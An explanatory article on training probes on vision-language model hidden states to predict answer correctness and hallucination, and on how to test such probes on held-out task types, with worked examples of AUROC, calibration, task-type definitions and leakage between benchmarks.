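# Testing probes on held-out task types in multimodal reasoning benchmarks

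## What is a probe, and how is its success measured?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the VLM's internal activations to predict something about its behaviour, usually whether it will answer a question correctly. Training the probe does not change the VLM. Multimodal reasoning benchmarks are collections of questions about images that researchers use to compare VLMs. They mix several task types, such as counting, chart reading and visual mathematics. Testing a probe on a held-out task type means scoring it on a type of question that was not in its training data.

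Probing is older than VLMs. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to studies from 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers on word embeddings to predict linguistic properties and so learn what a network's representations contain. Researchers who probe VLMs often also have a practical aim, which is to flag answers that may be wrong. A VLM's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, but a probe can flag doubtful answers with very little extra computation because the model already computes the activations the probe uses.

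### From an image question to a hidden state

*From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a picture of a few simple solids with the question "The big brown shiny thing is in what shape?" The right answer is "cube". A vision encoder, a separate network inside the VLM, turns the picture into a sequence of vectors called image tokens. The question becomes a sequence of text tokens, each standing for a word or part of a word. In the usual design, as described in *Grounded or Guessing?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), the image tokens go in front of the text tokens, and a language model processes them as one sequence.

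Each layer of the language model takes one vector per token and computes a new one, mixing in information from other positions. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight VLM with 8 billion parameters, has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state; Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per hidden state. A 1,000-token prompt therefore produces 36,000 hidden states in Qwen3-VL-8B, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which ones to read.

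Probes commonly read the model's state at the last token of the prompt. Text tokens in these models draw only on what comes before them, so the last one has access to the whole image and question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a study of a text-only model, gives two further reasons for this choice: the model has generated nothing yet, and a single linear projection turns the state there into the scores for the first answer token. Probes can also read other positions. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) distinguishes probes that read before the answer from probes that read after the model has processed the answer, and *CLOSE* (2026) reads the state at the first token of each object that a VLM mentions.

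A probe's score depends a good deal on which layer it reads. *ReLope* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on A-OKVQA, a benchmark of image questions that call for outside knowledge. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a probe on the last token scored 64.19 at layer 4, 82.03 at layer 24 and 80.07 at layer 28. A probe on the average of the image tokens at layer 24 scored 71.82. These results come from a single run on one model and one dataset. The best depth also depends on what the probe predicts. *CLOSE* found hallucinated objects easiest to detect about 40% to 60% of the way through the network.

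### The classifier

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. Write h for the hidden state, w for a list of weights of the same length and b for a single number. The probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid then converts that sum plus b into a probability p between 0 and 1. If h had only two entries, say (2, −1), with w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1, the total would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0 and p would be about 0.73. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers, which are the entries of w plus b. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) applies this formula to multiple-choice questions, with one prediction per option.

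Training needs labelled examples. For a correctness probe, the label y is 1 if the VLM answered correctly and 0 if it did not. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy,

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

averaged over the training examples. With p = 0.73 the loss is about 0.31 if the answer was right and 1.31 if it was wrong, so confident mistakes cost most. The gradient of L with respect to w is (p − y)h. A training step therefore moves w towards the hidden states of correct answers that the probe scored too low, and away from those of wrong answers that it scored too high. Where right answers far outnumber wrong ones, or the reverse, Khanmohammadi and colleagues reweight the examples so that both classes count equally in this part of the loss.

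A probe's good fit to its training examples proves very little. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a study of a text-only model, used 444 programming tasks and hidden states of 2,560 numbers each. With fewer examples than dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly, however they are labeled, so only questions outside the training set give a meaningful score. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also compresses each state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting the probe, and learns the compression from the training portion alone.

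A multilayer probe puts a further step between the hidden state and the output:

p = sigmoid(v·ReLU(Wh + c) + b).

Here W is a matrix, c and v are lists of numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Such a probe can detect combinations of features that no weighted sum captures. Sheta and colleagues used 512 intermediate units and adapted the output to several answer categories. A probe with that many units, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a single output has about 2.1 million parameters, and the extra capacity makes memorisation easier. Belinkov describes a 2019 check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained the same probe on random labels and subtracted that score from the real one. The difference tended to be large for linear probes and small for multilayer probes. Pimentel and colleagues, whom Belinkov also discusses, argue instead for the most powerful probe, because it gives the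 best estimate of the information present. Someone who only wants to predict errors needs to know only which probe does better on new questions.

Studies use the word "probe" for different kinds of model. A linear probe has a few thousand parameters, while the standard probe in Zeng and colleagues' experiments has 0.96 million. Enlarging their probe to about 30 million parameters raised its A-OKVQA score only from 81.94 to 83.87.

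### What probes predict, and where the labels come from

Most of the work on VLMs concerns one of three targets, most commonly whether the answer is correct. Researchers compare the VLM's answer to each question with a reference answer and label it 1 if correct or 0 if not. Exact matching works for a multiple-choice letter but fails on free text, where "a cube" and "cube-shaped" are equally right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues had another language model grade every answer, then checked 350 of its verdicts against human ones and found 98.3% agreement. Different VLMs get different questions wrong, so a probe for another VLM needs new labels as well as new hidden states.

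A hallucinated object is one that the model's text describes as present but that is not in the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two standard ways to detect them. The CHAIR metric compares the object nouns in a caption with a list of the objects annotators marked in the image. The POPE benchmark asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a X in the image?" about both present and absent objects, and counts a "yes" about an absent object as a hallucination. Both methods depend on the annotations, so a true statement can be counted as a hallucination if annotators overlooked the object. *HALP* (2026) tries to predict hallucination from a VLM's internal states before it generates any tokens.

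The remaining target is an answer given without using the image. A VLM may answer "yellow" to a question about a banana's colour because bananas are usually yellow. Annotators cannot see this in the output, so researchers run the model again with a different input. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares the model's responses to the question with and without its image, and treats the resulting label as a behavioural proxy. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the image with a random photograph and checked whether the first token of the answer changed. It stayed the same on 30.3% of test questions for Gemma-3-27B and on 62.9% for DeepSeek-VL2. Some of these matches must be coincidental, since the correct answer to a yes/no question can be "no" for both images.

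A model can ignore the image and still answer correctly. In the same experiment, Qwen3-VL-8B was right on 73.5% of the questions where swapping the image made no difference to the first token, and on 65.9% of the questions where it did. A probe that detects ignored images well could therefore be poor at detecting errors.

### Measuring success

The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For a correctness probe the positives are the correct answers. Suppose the probe gives three correct answers the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs, and each pair counts 1 if the correct answer has the higher score:

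| | Wrong answer, 0.6 | Wrong answer, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct answer, 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect probe scores 1. Many papers multiply the AUROC by 100, as in the layer comparison above.

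An AUROC of 0.5, the score expected from random guessing, can be too low a baseline for judging a probe. In the study of programming tasks, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.881, but prompt length alone reached 0.657, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder. The hidden state's contribution is therefore the gain from 0.657 to 0.881.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores in the example leaves the AUROC at 5/6, although the probe now gives its highest-scoring correct answer a probability of 0.45. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a probe is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. Khanmohammadi and colleagues measure the expected calibration error (ECE) by sorting answers into ten equal-width bins by score. They take the gap between the average score and the share of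 correct answers in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If 100 answers have a score of 0.9 and 80 of them are correct, while another 100 have a score of 0.3 and 35 are correct, the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05 and the ECE is 0.075.

A probe that gives every question the same probability, equal to the model's overall accuracy, has an ECE of zero but can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Real probes can also rank differently on AUROC and ECE. On Gemma-3-27B, Khanmohammadi and colleagues' probe had a higher AUROC than InternalInspector, a rival probe (76.56% against 74.15%), but a worse ECE (6.98% against 4.29%).

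In selective prediction, the system gives the VLM's answer only when p reaches a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the question on. Answering all five questions in the example yields 60% accuracy. A threshold of 0.65 keeps two answers, both correct, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps three, two of them correct. Accuracy on the answered questions means little without coverage, the share of questions answered. Zeng and colleagues use such a threshold to decide which questions to send from a small VLM to a larger, more expensive one. The larger model sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so a higher AUROC does not necessarily make the system better.

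Calibration matters when the threshold is supposed to guarantee a minimum accuracy. An operator can skip the least confident fifth of a batch using only a good ranking, but answering only when the chance of being right is at least 90% requires probabilities that match how often the answers are correct.

### Readable does not mean used

A high score shows that a probe trained on labels can read a property from a hidden state, but not that the VLM uses that property to produce its answer. Belinkov counts this among the main limits of the method, because the probe is trained separately from the model and its success establishes only a correlation.

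A probe can sometimes read the correct answer from a VLM's intermediate layers even when the model answers incorrectly. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used images in which the true count of something differs from the familiar one, and trained multilayer probes to read the count at every layer. In 62.5% of the cases where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the familiar number, the probes assigned the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer.

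Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, found something similar in a harder task. VLMs had to choose cards from a grid so that the selection met several constraints. With eight cards, four models found a valid selection in 5.75% to 12.5% of cases. Linear probes nevertheless predicted whether a given card belonged to the solution, with an average AUROC between 0.685 and 0.729. The probes did worse at predicting whether the model would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.521 to 0.611, though that estimate is noisy because there were so few successes.

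To test whether hidden states affect the answer, an experimenter has to change them and check whether the answer changes. Dai and colleagues took four-card problems that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had failed after a small change to one card, and replaced the model's hidden states with those from the unchanged version, which it had solved. Replacing the states across the whole prompt corrected 87.88% of the failures at block 24 of the network, but only 3.03% at block 27. This shows that the states at block 24 affect the answer. Because the experiment swaps entire states, it doesn't show whether the particular direction that a probe has found in them has any effect.

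Someone who only wants a warning of likely errors can accept that uncertainty, as long as the correlation holds. But the probe learned the correlation from particular questions, and the correlation may depend on a shortcut, such as prompt length, that predicts errors only on questions like those. A probe trained on counting and chart reading may separate right answers from wrong ones well on new counting and chart questions. Users will also ask about geometry problems, maps and medical scans, so it matters whether the probe works on types of question it was not trained on.

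## What counts as a held-out task type?

Questions belong to the same task type if they call for the same operation. To hold out a type, researchers must not use its questions to train the probe or to tune it, for instance by choosing which layer to read. They must also decide where one type ends and the next begins. Test questions can also be new to a probe in several lesser ways, which papers often describe as generalisation too.

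### From a new question to a new task type

Suppose a researcher trains a correctness probe on counting questions from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception tasks. One of them asks "How many dogs are there?" about a photograph of a park and offers four lettered options. Test questions can depart from it by degrees:

| What is new | Example test question | What may still help the probe |
|---|---|---|
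| Question | "How many benches are there?" about the same photograph | The photograph, if a blurred or crowded picture makes every question about it hard |
| Image | "How many dogs are there?" about a street scene | The familiar wording |
| Wording | "Count the dogs in this picture", about a beach | The dataset's style of photograph and usual range of counts |
| Dataset, same type | A counting question with lettered options from CV-Bench, another vision benchmark | The answer format, and anything specific to counting |
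| Answer format | A counting question that requires a typed number | Anything specific to counting, such as large counts being hard |
| Task type | "Which of the two marked points is closer to the camera?" | Only signs of difficulty that both types share |

A random split of a benchmark may not even guarantee new images. MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures, has 6,141 questions but only 5,487 different images and 4,746 different question texts (Lu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Splitting it at random would probably put some of the same images and many of the same question texts in both the training and test sets.

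The order is only rough. For a probe that reads the last token of the prompt, switching from lettered options to typed numbers changes what the VLM is about to produce, which could affect the probe more than switching from counting to depth. Several changes also tend to happen at once. Moving from BLINK's counting questions to a chart benchmark changes the images, wording, dataset and task type, and often the answer format. If the score drops, the test alone can't show which change caused it.

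### Ways to draw the types

Most researchers start from the categories a benchmark already has. MMStar has six: coarse perception, fine-grained perception, instance reasoning, logical reasoning, mathematics, and science and technology. MMMU has 30 academic subjects. *Do All Individual Layers Help?* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes both among its six benchmarks. MMStar's categories are mostly abilities, while MMMU's are fields of knowledge. Charts, tables and diagrams can appear in several MMMU subjects, so holding out economics may leave plenty of chart reading in the training set.

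The categories of VisualPuzzles are closer to operations. Song, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPuzzles*, collected 1,168 puzzles that need little specialist knowledge, and annotators sorted them into five kinds of reasoning:

- algorithmic: applying the rules of a procedure (262 puzzles)
- analogical: working out how a pair of things are related (211)
- deductive: drawing conclusions from given premises (200)
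- inductive: finding the rule behind a pattern (209)
- spatial: interpreting and manipulating spatial relationships (286)

Every puzzle has four options, so a researcher can hold out one category without changing the number of choices. But the options are images in 57% of the puzzles and text in the rest, and that mix could still differ between categories. Near-chance accuracy can also make a correctness probe's results hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 51.5% of the deductive puzzles correctly but 23.7% of the analogical ones, where guessing would give 25%. If a model is guessing, its right answers are mostly luck, and a probe's failure to predict them is weak evidence about transfer.

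Categories can also overlap. In MathVista, a question can belong to more than one of the seven types of mathematical reasoning. The shares that Lu and colleagues report for these types add up to 144.9%, or about 1.4 types per question. All four of its geometry datasets have both geometry and algebra as their main skills, so someone who wants to hold out algebra has to remove those geometry questions from the training set too.

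Splitting by source dataset is easier, since every question has exactly one immediate source. But datasets don't match operations one to one. BLINK and CV-Bench both contain counting questions, along with other tasks. In MathVista the two ways of splitting are hard to separate, because Lu and colleagues derived the reasoning labels largely from the source datasets. Experts who relabelled 1,000 questions chose exactly the same set of types for 94.1% of them, so deriving labels this way seems accurate enough. Still, a probe that fails on MathVista's "scientific" questions may be failing on the particular datasets that supply them.

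Task types can also be divided by answer format, and some studies of text-only models group their datasets this way. In MathVista, 55.2% of the questions are multiple-choice and 44.8% are free-form. Holding out the free-form questions tests whether a probe depends on the format, but these questions can involve the same reasoning as the multiple-choice questions used for training.

The most direct way to define a task type is by the operation it requires, which synthetic benchmarks can specify exactly. In CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated scenes of simple solids, each question comes with a small program. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) gives an example with three steps: select the red objects, find what is to their left, and count the results. A researcher can hold out counting by removing every question whose program contains a count. Removing only those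 whose program ends in a count would miss other questions that require counting, such as whether there are more cubes than spheres. Photographs and exam questions rarely come with programs, so annotators have to infer the operations, and a VLM may not solve the question in the way they expect.

A single question can belong to quite different types under these schemes. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, use an example that asks by how many percentage points a company's share price fell between January 2021 and January 2022. It could be classified as follows:

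| Scheme | Type |
|---|---|
| Kim and Moon's visual capabilities | Chart value reading |
| MathVista's tasks | Figure question answering |
| MathVista's reasoning types | Statistical, and arithmetic if the answer needs a subtraction |
| Academic subject, as in MMMU | Business |
| Source dataset | ChartQAPro |
| Answer format | Free-form |
| Required operations | Find two values and subtract, unless the chart prints the difference |

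Suppose the training set leaves out chart value reading but keeps chart reasoning, which Kim and Moon treat as a separate category. The share-price question then belongs to a held-out type in their scheme. However, the training set still includes questions from the same source dataset, because ChartQAPro also supplies questions for chart reasoning, and it may also include questions that require subtraction.

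### Thirteen visual capabilities

Kim and Moon built their scheme to find out whether VLMs know in advance which kinds of task they are bad at. They grouped 12,855 questions from 19 benchmarks into 13 categories, which they call capability axes:

| Axis | What the VLM has to do | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute recognition | Recognise colour, material or state | MMStar, MMVP, SEED-Bench |
| Counting | Count objects of a given kind | BLINK, CV-Bench, TallyQA |
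| Expert-level questions | Answer college-level questions that use an image | MMMU-Pro, MMStar |
| High-resolution search | Find a small object in a large image | V*Bench, HR-Bench |
| Relative depth | Judge which of two things is closer to the camera | BLINK, CV-Bench |
| OCR | Read text in an image | OCRBench |
| Visual math | Solve problems that depend on a figure | MATH-Vision, MathVista, MathVerse |
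| 3D distance | Judge which of two objects is closer to another object | CV-Bench |
| Chart reasoning | Compare values, judge trends or check claims | ChartQA, ChartQAPro |
| Chart value reading | Read a value, label or title | ChartQAPro, CharXiv |
| Spatial relations | Judge relative position, such as left or above | BLINK, CV-Bench |
| Hallucination resistance | Avoid claiming things that are not in the image | HallusionBench, AMBER |
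| Multi-view reasoning | Relate several photographs of one scene | MMSI-Bench |

Most of the axes correspond to operations, but expert-level questions are closer to a level of difficulty, and high-resolution search depends partly on image size. Kim and Moon tested whether each axis measures a single ability. If two benchmarks both measure counting, for example, models that do well on one should do well on the other. They compared the rankings of 27 open-weight VLMs across each axis's sources, corrected the correlations for the limited number of questions, and rejected an axis if the correlation between two sources was clearly below 0.7. They also required each axis to separate strong models from weak ones by more than chance variation.

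Eleven axes passed. Hallucination resistance failed because its sources disagreed, and multi-view reasoning failed because the models' scores were too similar. Strong models tend to do well on every benchmark, which can make unrelated sources appear to agree, so Kim and Moon repeated the comparison after subtracting each model's average accuracy. The sources still agreed for seven axes. They no longer agreed for chart reasoning, chart value reading and spatial relations, and 3D distance had only one source. A held-out test on charts could therefore give different results depending on which chart benchmark supplies the questions, even under the same label.

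Kim and Moon also trained VLMs to predict their own accuracy, and needed to test them on task types that were new to this training. They divided the axes by benchmark or subset into 31 finer kinds, so counting in BLINK, CV-Bench and TallyQA became three kinds. They then split the kinds into four groups by axis and tested each kind only on a model whose training had excluded its whole axis. Otherwise, a model tested on BLINK's counting questions could have trained on TallyQA's, so the dataset would have been new but the task type familiar. The same design would suit probes, although Kim and Moon only briefly mention a linear probe, which revealed little about model-specific weaknesses.

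### New combinations of familiar parts

Some benchmarks keep the operations the same and change how they combine. CLEVR-CoGenT, a version of CLEVR, changes which colours go with which shapes. According to *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry* (2022), cubes in the training set are grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, and the test set swaps the two lists. A test question may ask about a new combination, such as a red cube, but it uses the same operations, such as counting. *COVR* (2021) applies a similar idea to real photographs, but recombines parts of the question. In one of its splits, only the test set combines a quantifier with a conjunction, as in "Are all the dogs brown and asleep?" The models tested had low generalisation scores, between 0% and 70%, on 10 of 21 splits.

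Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, distinguish three kinds of generalisation. Their benchmark, gCOG, consists of instructions about coloured letters on a 10 × 10 grid. For example, the correct answer to "Exist red d" is true if the grid contains a red d. Eight operators, 26 letters and ten colours give 2,080 such basic instructions, which can be joined into longer ones with if-then-else conditions. Ito and colleagues trained six small architectures from scratch on symbols standing for the words and objects.

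Distractor generalisation is the ability to follow an instruction when there are more irrelevant objects than in training. The models were trained on grids with one to five distractors, then tested on grids with 10, 20, 30 or 40. Two architectures with cross-attention, a mechanism that uses the instruction to find relevant parts of the grid, performed well. Most of the others lost accuracy as the number of distractors rose.

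Systematic generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model trained on "Exist blue a" and "Get Location red b" might be tested on "Exist red b". All six architectures scored above 78% on such tests, where chance was about 33%, and the two with cross-attention scored above 97%. New combinations of operators in instructions with one condition were harder. The best architecture scored 75.4% on familiar combinations and 65.7% on new ones.

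Productive generalisation means handling longer structures than any in training. The models were trained on single instructions and instructions with one condition, then tested on deeper instructions with several conditions. Every architecture scored at or below chance on this test.

None of these tests holds out a task type in the sense used here, because they change the clutter, the pairing or the length but keep the same operators. They are useful as intermediate steps for a probe. A researcher could train a correctness probe on pictures with few objects and test it on crowded ones, or train it on one-step chart questions and test it on multi-step ones. If the probe already fails there, its failure on a new task type is less surprising. The scores from these tests do not carry over to VLMs, which are far larger and have trained on huge collections of real images and text.

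### Measuring how far apart two types are

A VLM might process counting and chart reading in similar ways even though the tasks have different names. Researchers can measure this instead of relying on labels. In *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models*, Sachdeva, Uppal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on each of 13 BLINK tasks separately, then checked how accuracy on the other tasks changed.

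A gain of two percentage points means more at 96% than at 40%, so they divide the change by the room that was left for improvement. Their Perfection Gap Factor for the effect of source task i on target task j is

PGF(i→j) = (accuracy on j after training on i − accuracy on j before) / (ceiling for j − accuracy on j before).

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If accuracy rises from 90% to 93% and the ceiling is 95%, the PGF is 3/5, or 0.60. A rise from 40% to 50% with the same ceiling gives 10/55, or 0.18. Negative values mean that training on i made the model worse at j. The measure is very sensitive when accuracy is near the ceiling. A drop from 98% to 97% gives −0.5 with a ceiling of 100% and −1 with a ceiling of 99%. The paper's worked example gives −0.50 for a ceiling of 99%, which seems to be a mistake. The main experiments used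 a ceiling of 100%.

In the 32-billion-parameter model, nine tasks all improved performance on one another. They include counting, relative depth, spatial relations and visual similarity. Four others all reduced performance on one another: forensic detection (spotting fake images), multi-view reasoning, object localisation and semantic correspondence (matching equivalent parts of different objects). In the two smaller models, the largest such groups had three or four tasks, so relatedness depends on the model as well as the tasks.

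A probe study could use the PGF to estimate how far a held-out type is from the training types. For each held-out type, the researcher would average the PGF from the training types, or take the highest value, and compare it with the probe's loss of AUROC. Relative depth would count as near if the probe were trained on the other eight tasks of the mutually helpful group. Forensic detection would count as distant if the probe were trained on the three tasks that harm it. If probes lost more AUROC on distant types, researchers would have some basis for predicting how a probe will do on an untested type. The PGF also has a direction, since training on task i can help task j more than training on j helps i. This suits a held-out test, which measures transfer from the training types to the held-out type.

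But Sachdeva and colleagues measured the transfer of a skill, not of a probe's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Two tasks could share visual features while their errors look quite different in the hidden states. Fine-tuning on one task may also improve performance on another merely by teaching the VLM how to respond to multiple-choice questions, which make up most of their evaluation. Experiments are needed to test whether the PGF predicts anything about probes.

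Liu and colleagues measure how related two tasks are without any fine-tuning. They disable the attention mechanism in the VLM's language model one layer at a time and record how much accuracy on a task changes. For a 32-layer model, this gives each task a list of 32 numbers, which they call a Task-Layer Interaction Vector. The distance between two tasks is 1 − r, where r is the Pearson correlation between their lists. Suppose that disabling four layers one at a time changes accuracy on counting by +2, −1, −6 and +1 points, and on chart reading by +4, −2, −12 and +2. The second list is exactly twice the first, so r is 1 and the distance is 0. The distance depends only on the pattern across layers and is the same in both directions.

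Applied to nearly 100 tasks from six benchmarks, this method produced seven clusters that only partly match the benchmarks' labels. One cluster contains arithmetic, geometry, algebra and mathematical word problems, but also "Cities" and a category of informational texts. Tasks labelled "math" ended up in two other clusters, and physics shares a cluster with art and design. Some of this may be noise, because one or two answers can noticeably change the accuracy on a task with few questions. The supplement to *Do All Individual Layers Help?* also reports that the same task can have a very different vector in another VLM, so researchers would have to measure these distances again for each VLM they probe.

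### Leakage between types

A task type is not fully held out if its questions, images or templates also reached the training set by another route. This is easy to overlook when benchmarks reuse older datasets. MathVista draws on three new datasets and 28 older ones, including ChartQA, ScienceQA and A-OKVQA, so a probe trained on A-OKVQA, like those of Zeng and colleagues, may be tested on questions from its training set. Liu and colleagues included both MathVista and ScienceQA in their comparison, and an overlap there could make some tasks look more closely related than they are. VisualPuzzles also contains questions adapted from earlier benchmarks. Checking benchmark names is not enough to rule out such overlaps, so the researcher has to trace each question to its original dataset and search for duplicate images and texts.

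Different types can also share images and templates without sharing questions. In Kim and Moon's scheme, CV-Bench supplies questions for counting, relative depth, 3D distance and spatial relations. Their example questions for the last three all mark objects with coloured boxes. If a probe were trained on relative depth and tested on 3D distance, the test questions would have the same kind of picture, the same boxes and similar wording. The probe could then score well by detecting which marked scenes are hard for the VLM. A stricter test would exclude every CV-Bench question from training along with the held-out type, or take the test questions from a dataset that the training types do not use.

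A task type that is new to the probe may have appeared in the VLM's own training data, which could include thousands of chart questions, for example. This does not invalidate the test, but success on such a type does not show that the probe would work on one that is new to both the probe and the VLM.

The problem is worse if the VLM has memorised the test questions themselves. Some of its correct answers then come from recall, and the hidden states behind them may differ from those behind answers it worked out. Lu and colleagues withheld the answers to 5,141 of MathVista's questions to prevent this, but many of those questions come from public datasets that may include the answers. Ito and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by training their models from scratch. Researchers who probe existing VLMs usually cannot inspect the full training data, so their best protection against memorised answers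 is to use questions written after the VLM's training ended.

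## Why is transfer to a new task type a stronger test than a score on known types?

On a benchmark that mixes task types, a probe can score well without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones within any type. Suppose a VLM answers 90 of 100 counting questions correctly but only 30 of 100 chart questions, and a correctness probe detects only the task type. The probe gives every counting question a score of 0.9 and every chart question 0.3.

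The per-type AUROC compares answers only within one type. All the scores there are equal, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5 for both types. The pooled AUROC compares all the answers together. There are 120 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, which makes 9,600 pairs:

| Correct answer from | Wrong answer from | Pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Charts | 90 × 70 = 6,300 | 1 | 6,300 |
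| Counting | Counting | 90 × 10 = 900 | ½ | 450 |
| Charts | Charts | 30 × 70 = 2,100 | ½ | 1,050 |
| Charts | Counting | 30 × 10 = 300 | 0 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 7,800/9,600, or 0.8125. The probe is also perfectly calibrated, since 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct, as are 30% of those it scores at 0.3.

For two equally large types with accuracies a and b, where a is the higher, a probe that recognises only the type has

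pooled AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b) / [2(a + b)(2 − a − b)].

If the accuracies are equal, this gives 0.5. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 51.5% on deductive and 23.7% on analogical puzzles in VisualPuzzles, it gives about 0.65.

In the example, 69% of the pairs compare answers from different types. With ten types, five at each accuracy, the share would be 94%, and a probe's performance within types would hardly affect the pooled score. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found this effect in text-only models that answered each question several times. For one measure of the model's certainty, the AUROC was 0.583 when both answers were to the same question and 0.801 when they were to different questions. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, because on average 99.05% of the pairs compared answers to different questions.

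*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) found a similar gap for AI agents that attempt each task repeatedly. On one collection of runs, information about the task alone predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826, even though it cannot distinguish two runs of the same task. Predictors that used the agent's actions scored 0.732 to 0.752 pooled, but only 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks. For the same reason, *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) reports pooled AUROC only for completeness, not as a headline result.

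### Hidden states carry the task type

The example assumes that a probe can recognise the task type from a hidden state. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* (ICML 2025), Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) give evidence that VLMs represent a task in nearly the same way whether it is specified in words or pictures. They used six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an animal's young, and could specify each with an instruction, text examples such as "Greece : Athens", or pictures paired with answers.

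They took the hidden state at a separator token near the end of five text examples and inserted it at the matching position while the model processed a new picture. The model received no other information about the task. With the inserted state, Idefics2, the best of their three VLMs, answered correctly 51% of the time, and the other two models reached 31% and 32%. Idefics2 scored 1% without the inserted state and 18% when the text examples were placed in its prompt instead. A single hidden state can therefore carry enough information about the task to affect the answer.

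In a middle layer of Idefics2, these states grouped mainly by task, whether the examples were text or pictures, although the two food tasks overlapped. When Luo and colleagues converted middle-layer states into words, they got rough summaries of the task, such as "currency" or "species". These summaries dominated from about 50% to 90% of the way through the network, a range that correctness probes often use. But the tasks were short lookups and the models are old, so it's uncertain how distinctly a current VLM represents counting and chart reading.

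In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to read something close to task type in four text-only models. They sorted user requests into eight classes by whether a request needs outside information, needs processing such as arithmetic, or changes something in the world. The probes read the last token of the prompt and identified all three properties correctly for 92.5% to 94.8% of test requests, many of them from topics or benchmarks absent from training. On requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by about 20 to 24 percentage points, so familiar words can't fully explain their accuracy.

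A correctness probe can lower its training loss by recognising the task type. In the counting and chart example, a probe that predicts the overall accuracy of 0.6 for every question has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.673. If it recognises the type and predicts each type's accuracy instead, the loss falls to 0.468. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) describes the same problem with subject matter. If a model hallucinates more about history, a probe can predict hallucinations by recognising history questions.

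### A perfect score that a dataset could explain

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, tested whether a text-only model has separate internal representations for three kinds of reasoning. They gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions, 250 from each of three benchmarks, and labelled each question by its benchmark:

| Benchmark | Question | Options | Label | Model's accuracy |
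|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | Logic problem with a passage | 4 | Deductive | 73.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Science question | 4 | Inductive | 93.6% |
| αNLI | Choose the hypothesis that best explains two observations | 2 | Abductive | 91.2% |

A linear probe was trained on the last prompt token at each layer and tested on questions left out of its training. At layer 32 of 40, it identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A second probe, trained to identify the benchmark, necessarily reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels divide the questions in the same way.

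Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove format from the hidden states. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict each state from its benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from each state and trained new probes on the residual. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the chance level of 33.3%. They concluded that format explained the whole separation.

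But the fall was largely a result of the method. Each benchmark has only one reasoning label, so removing information about the benchmark from the states also removes information about the label. After the subtraction, the three groups of states have almost the same average, and a linear probe has almost nothing left to learn from. The fall would have been much the same even if the model did represent deduction separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal, and they leave to future work a milder version that removes only option count and response length.

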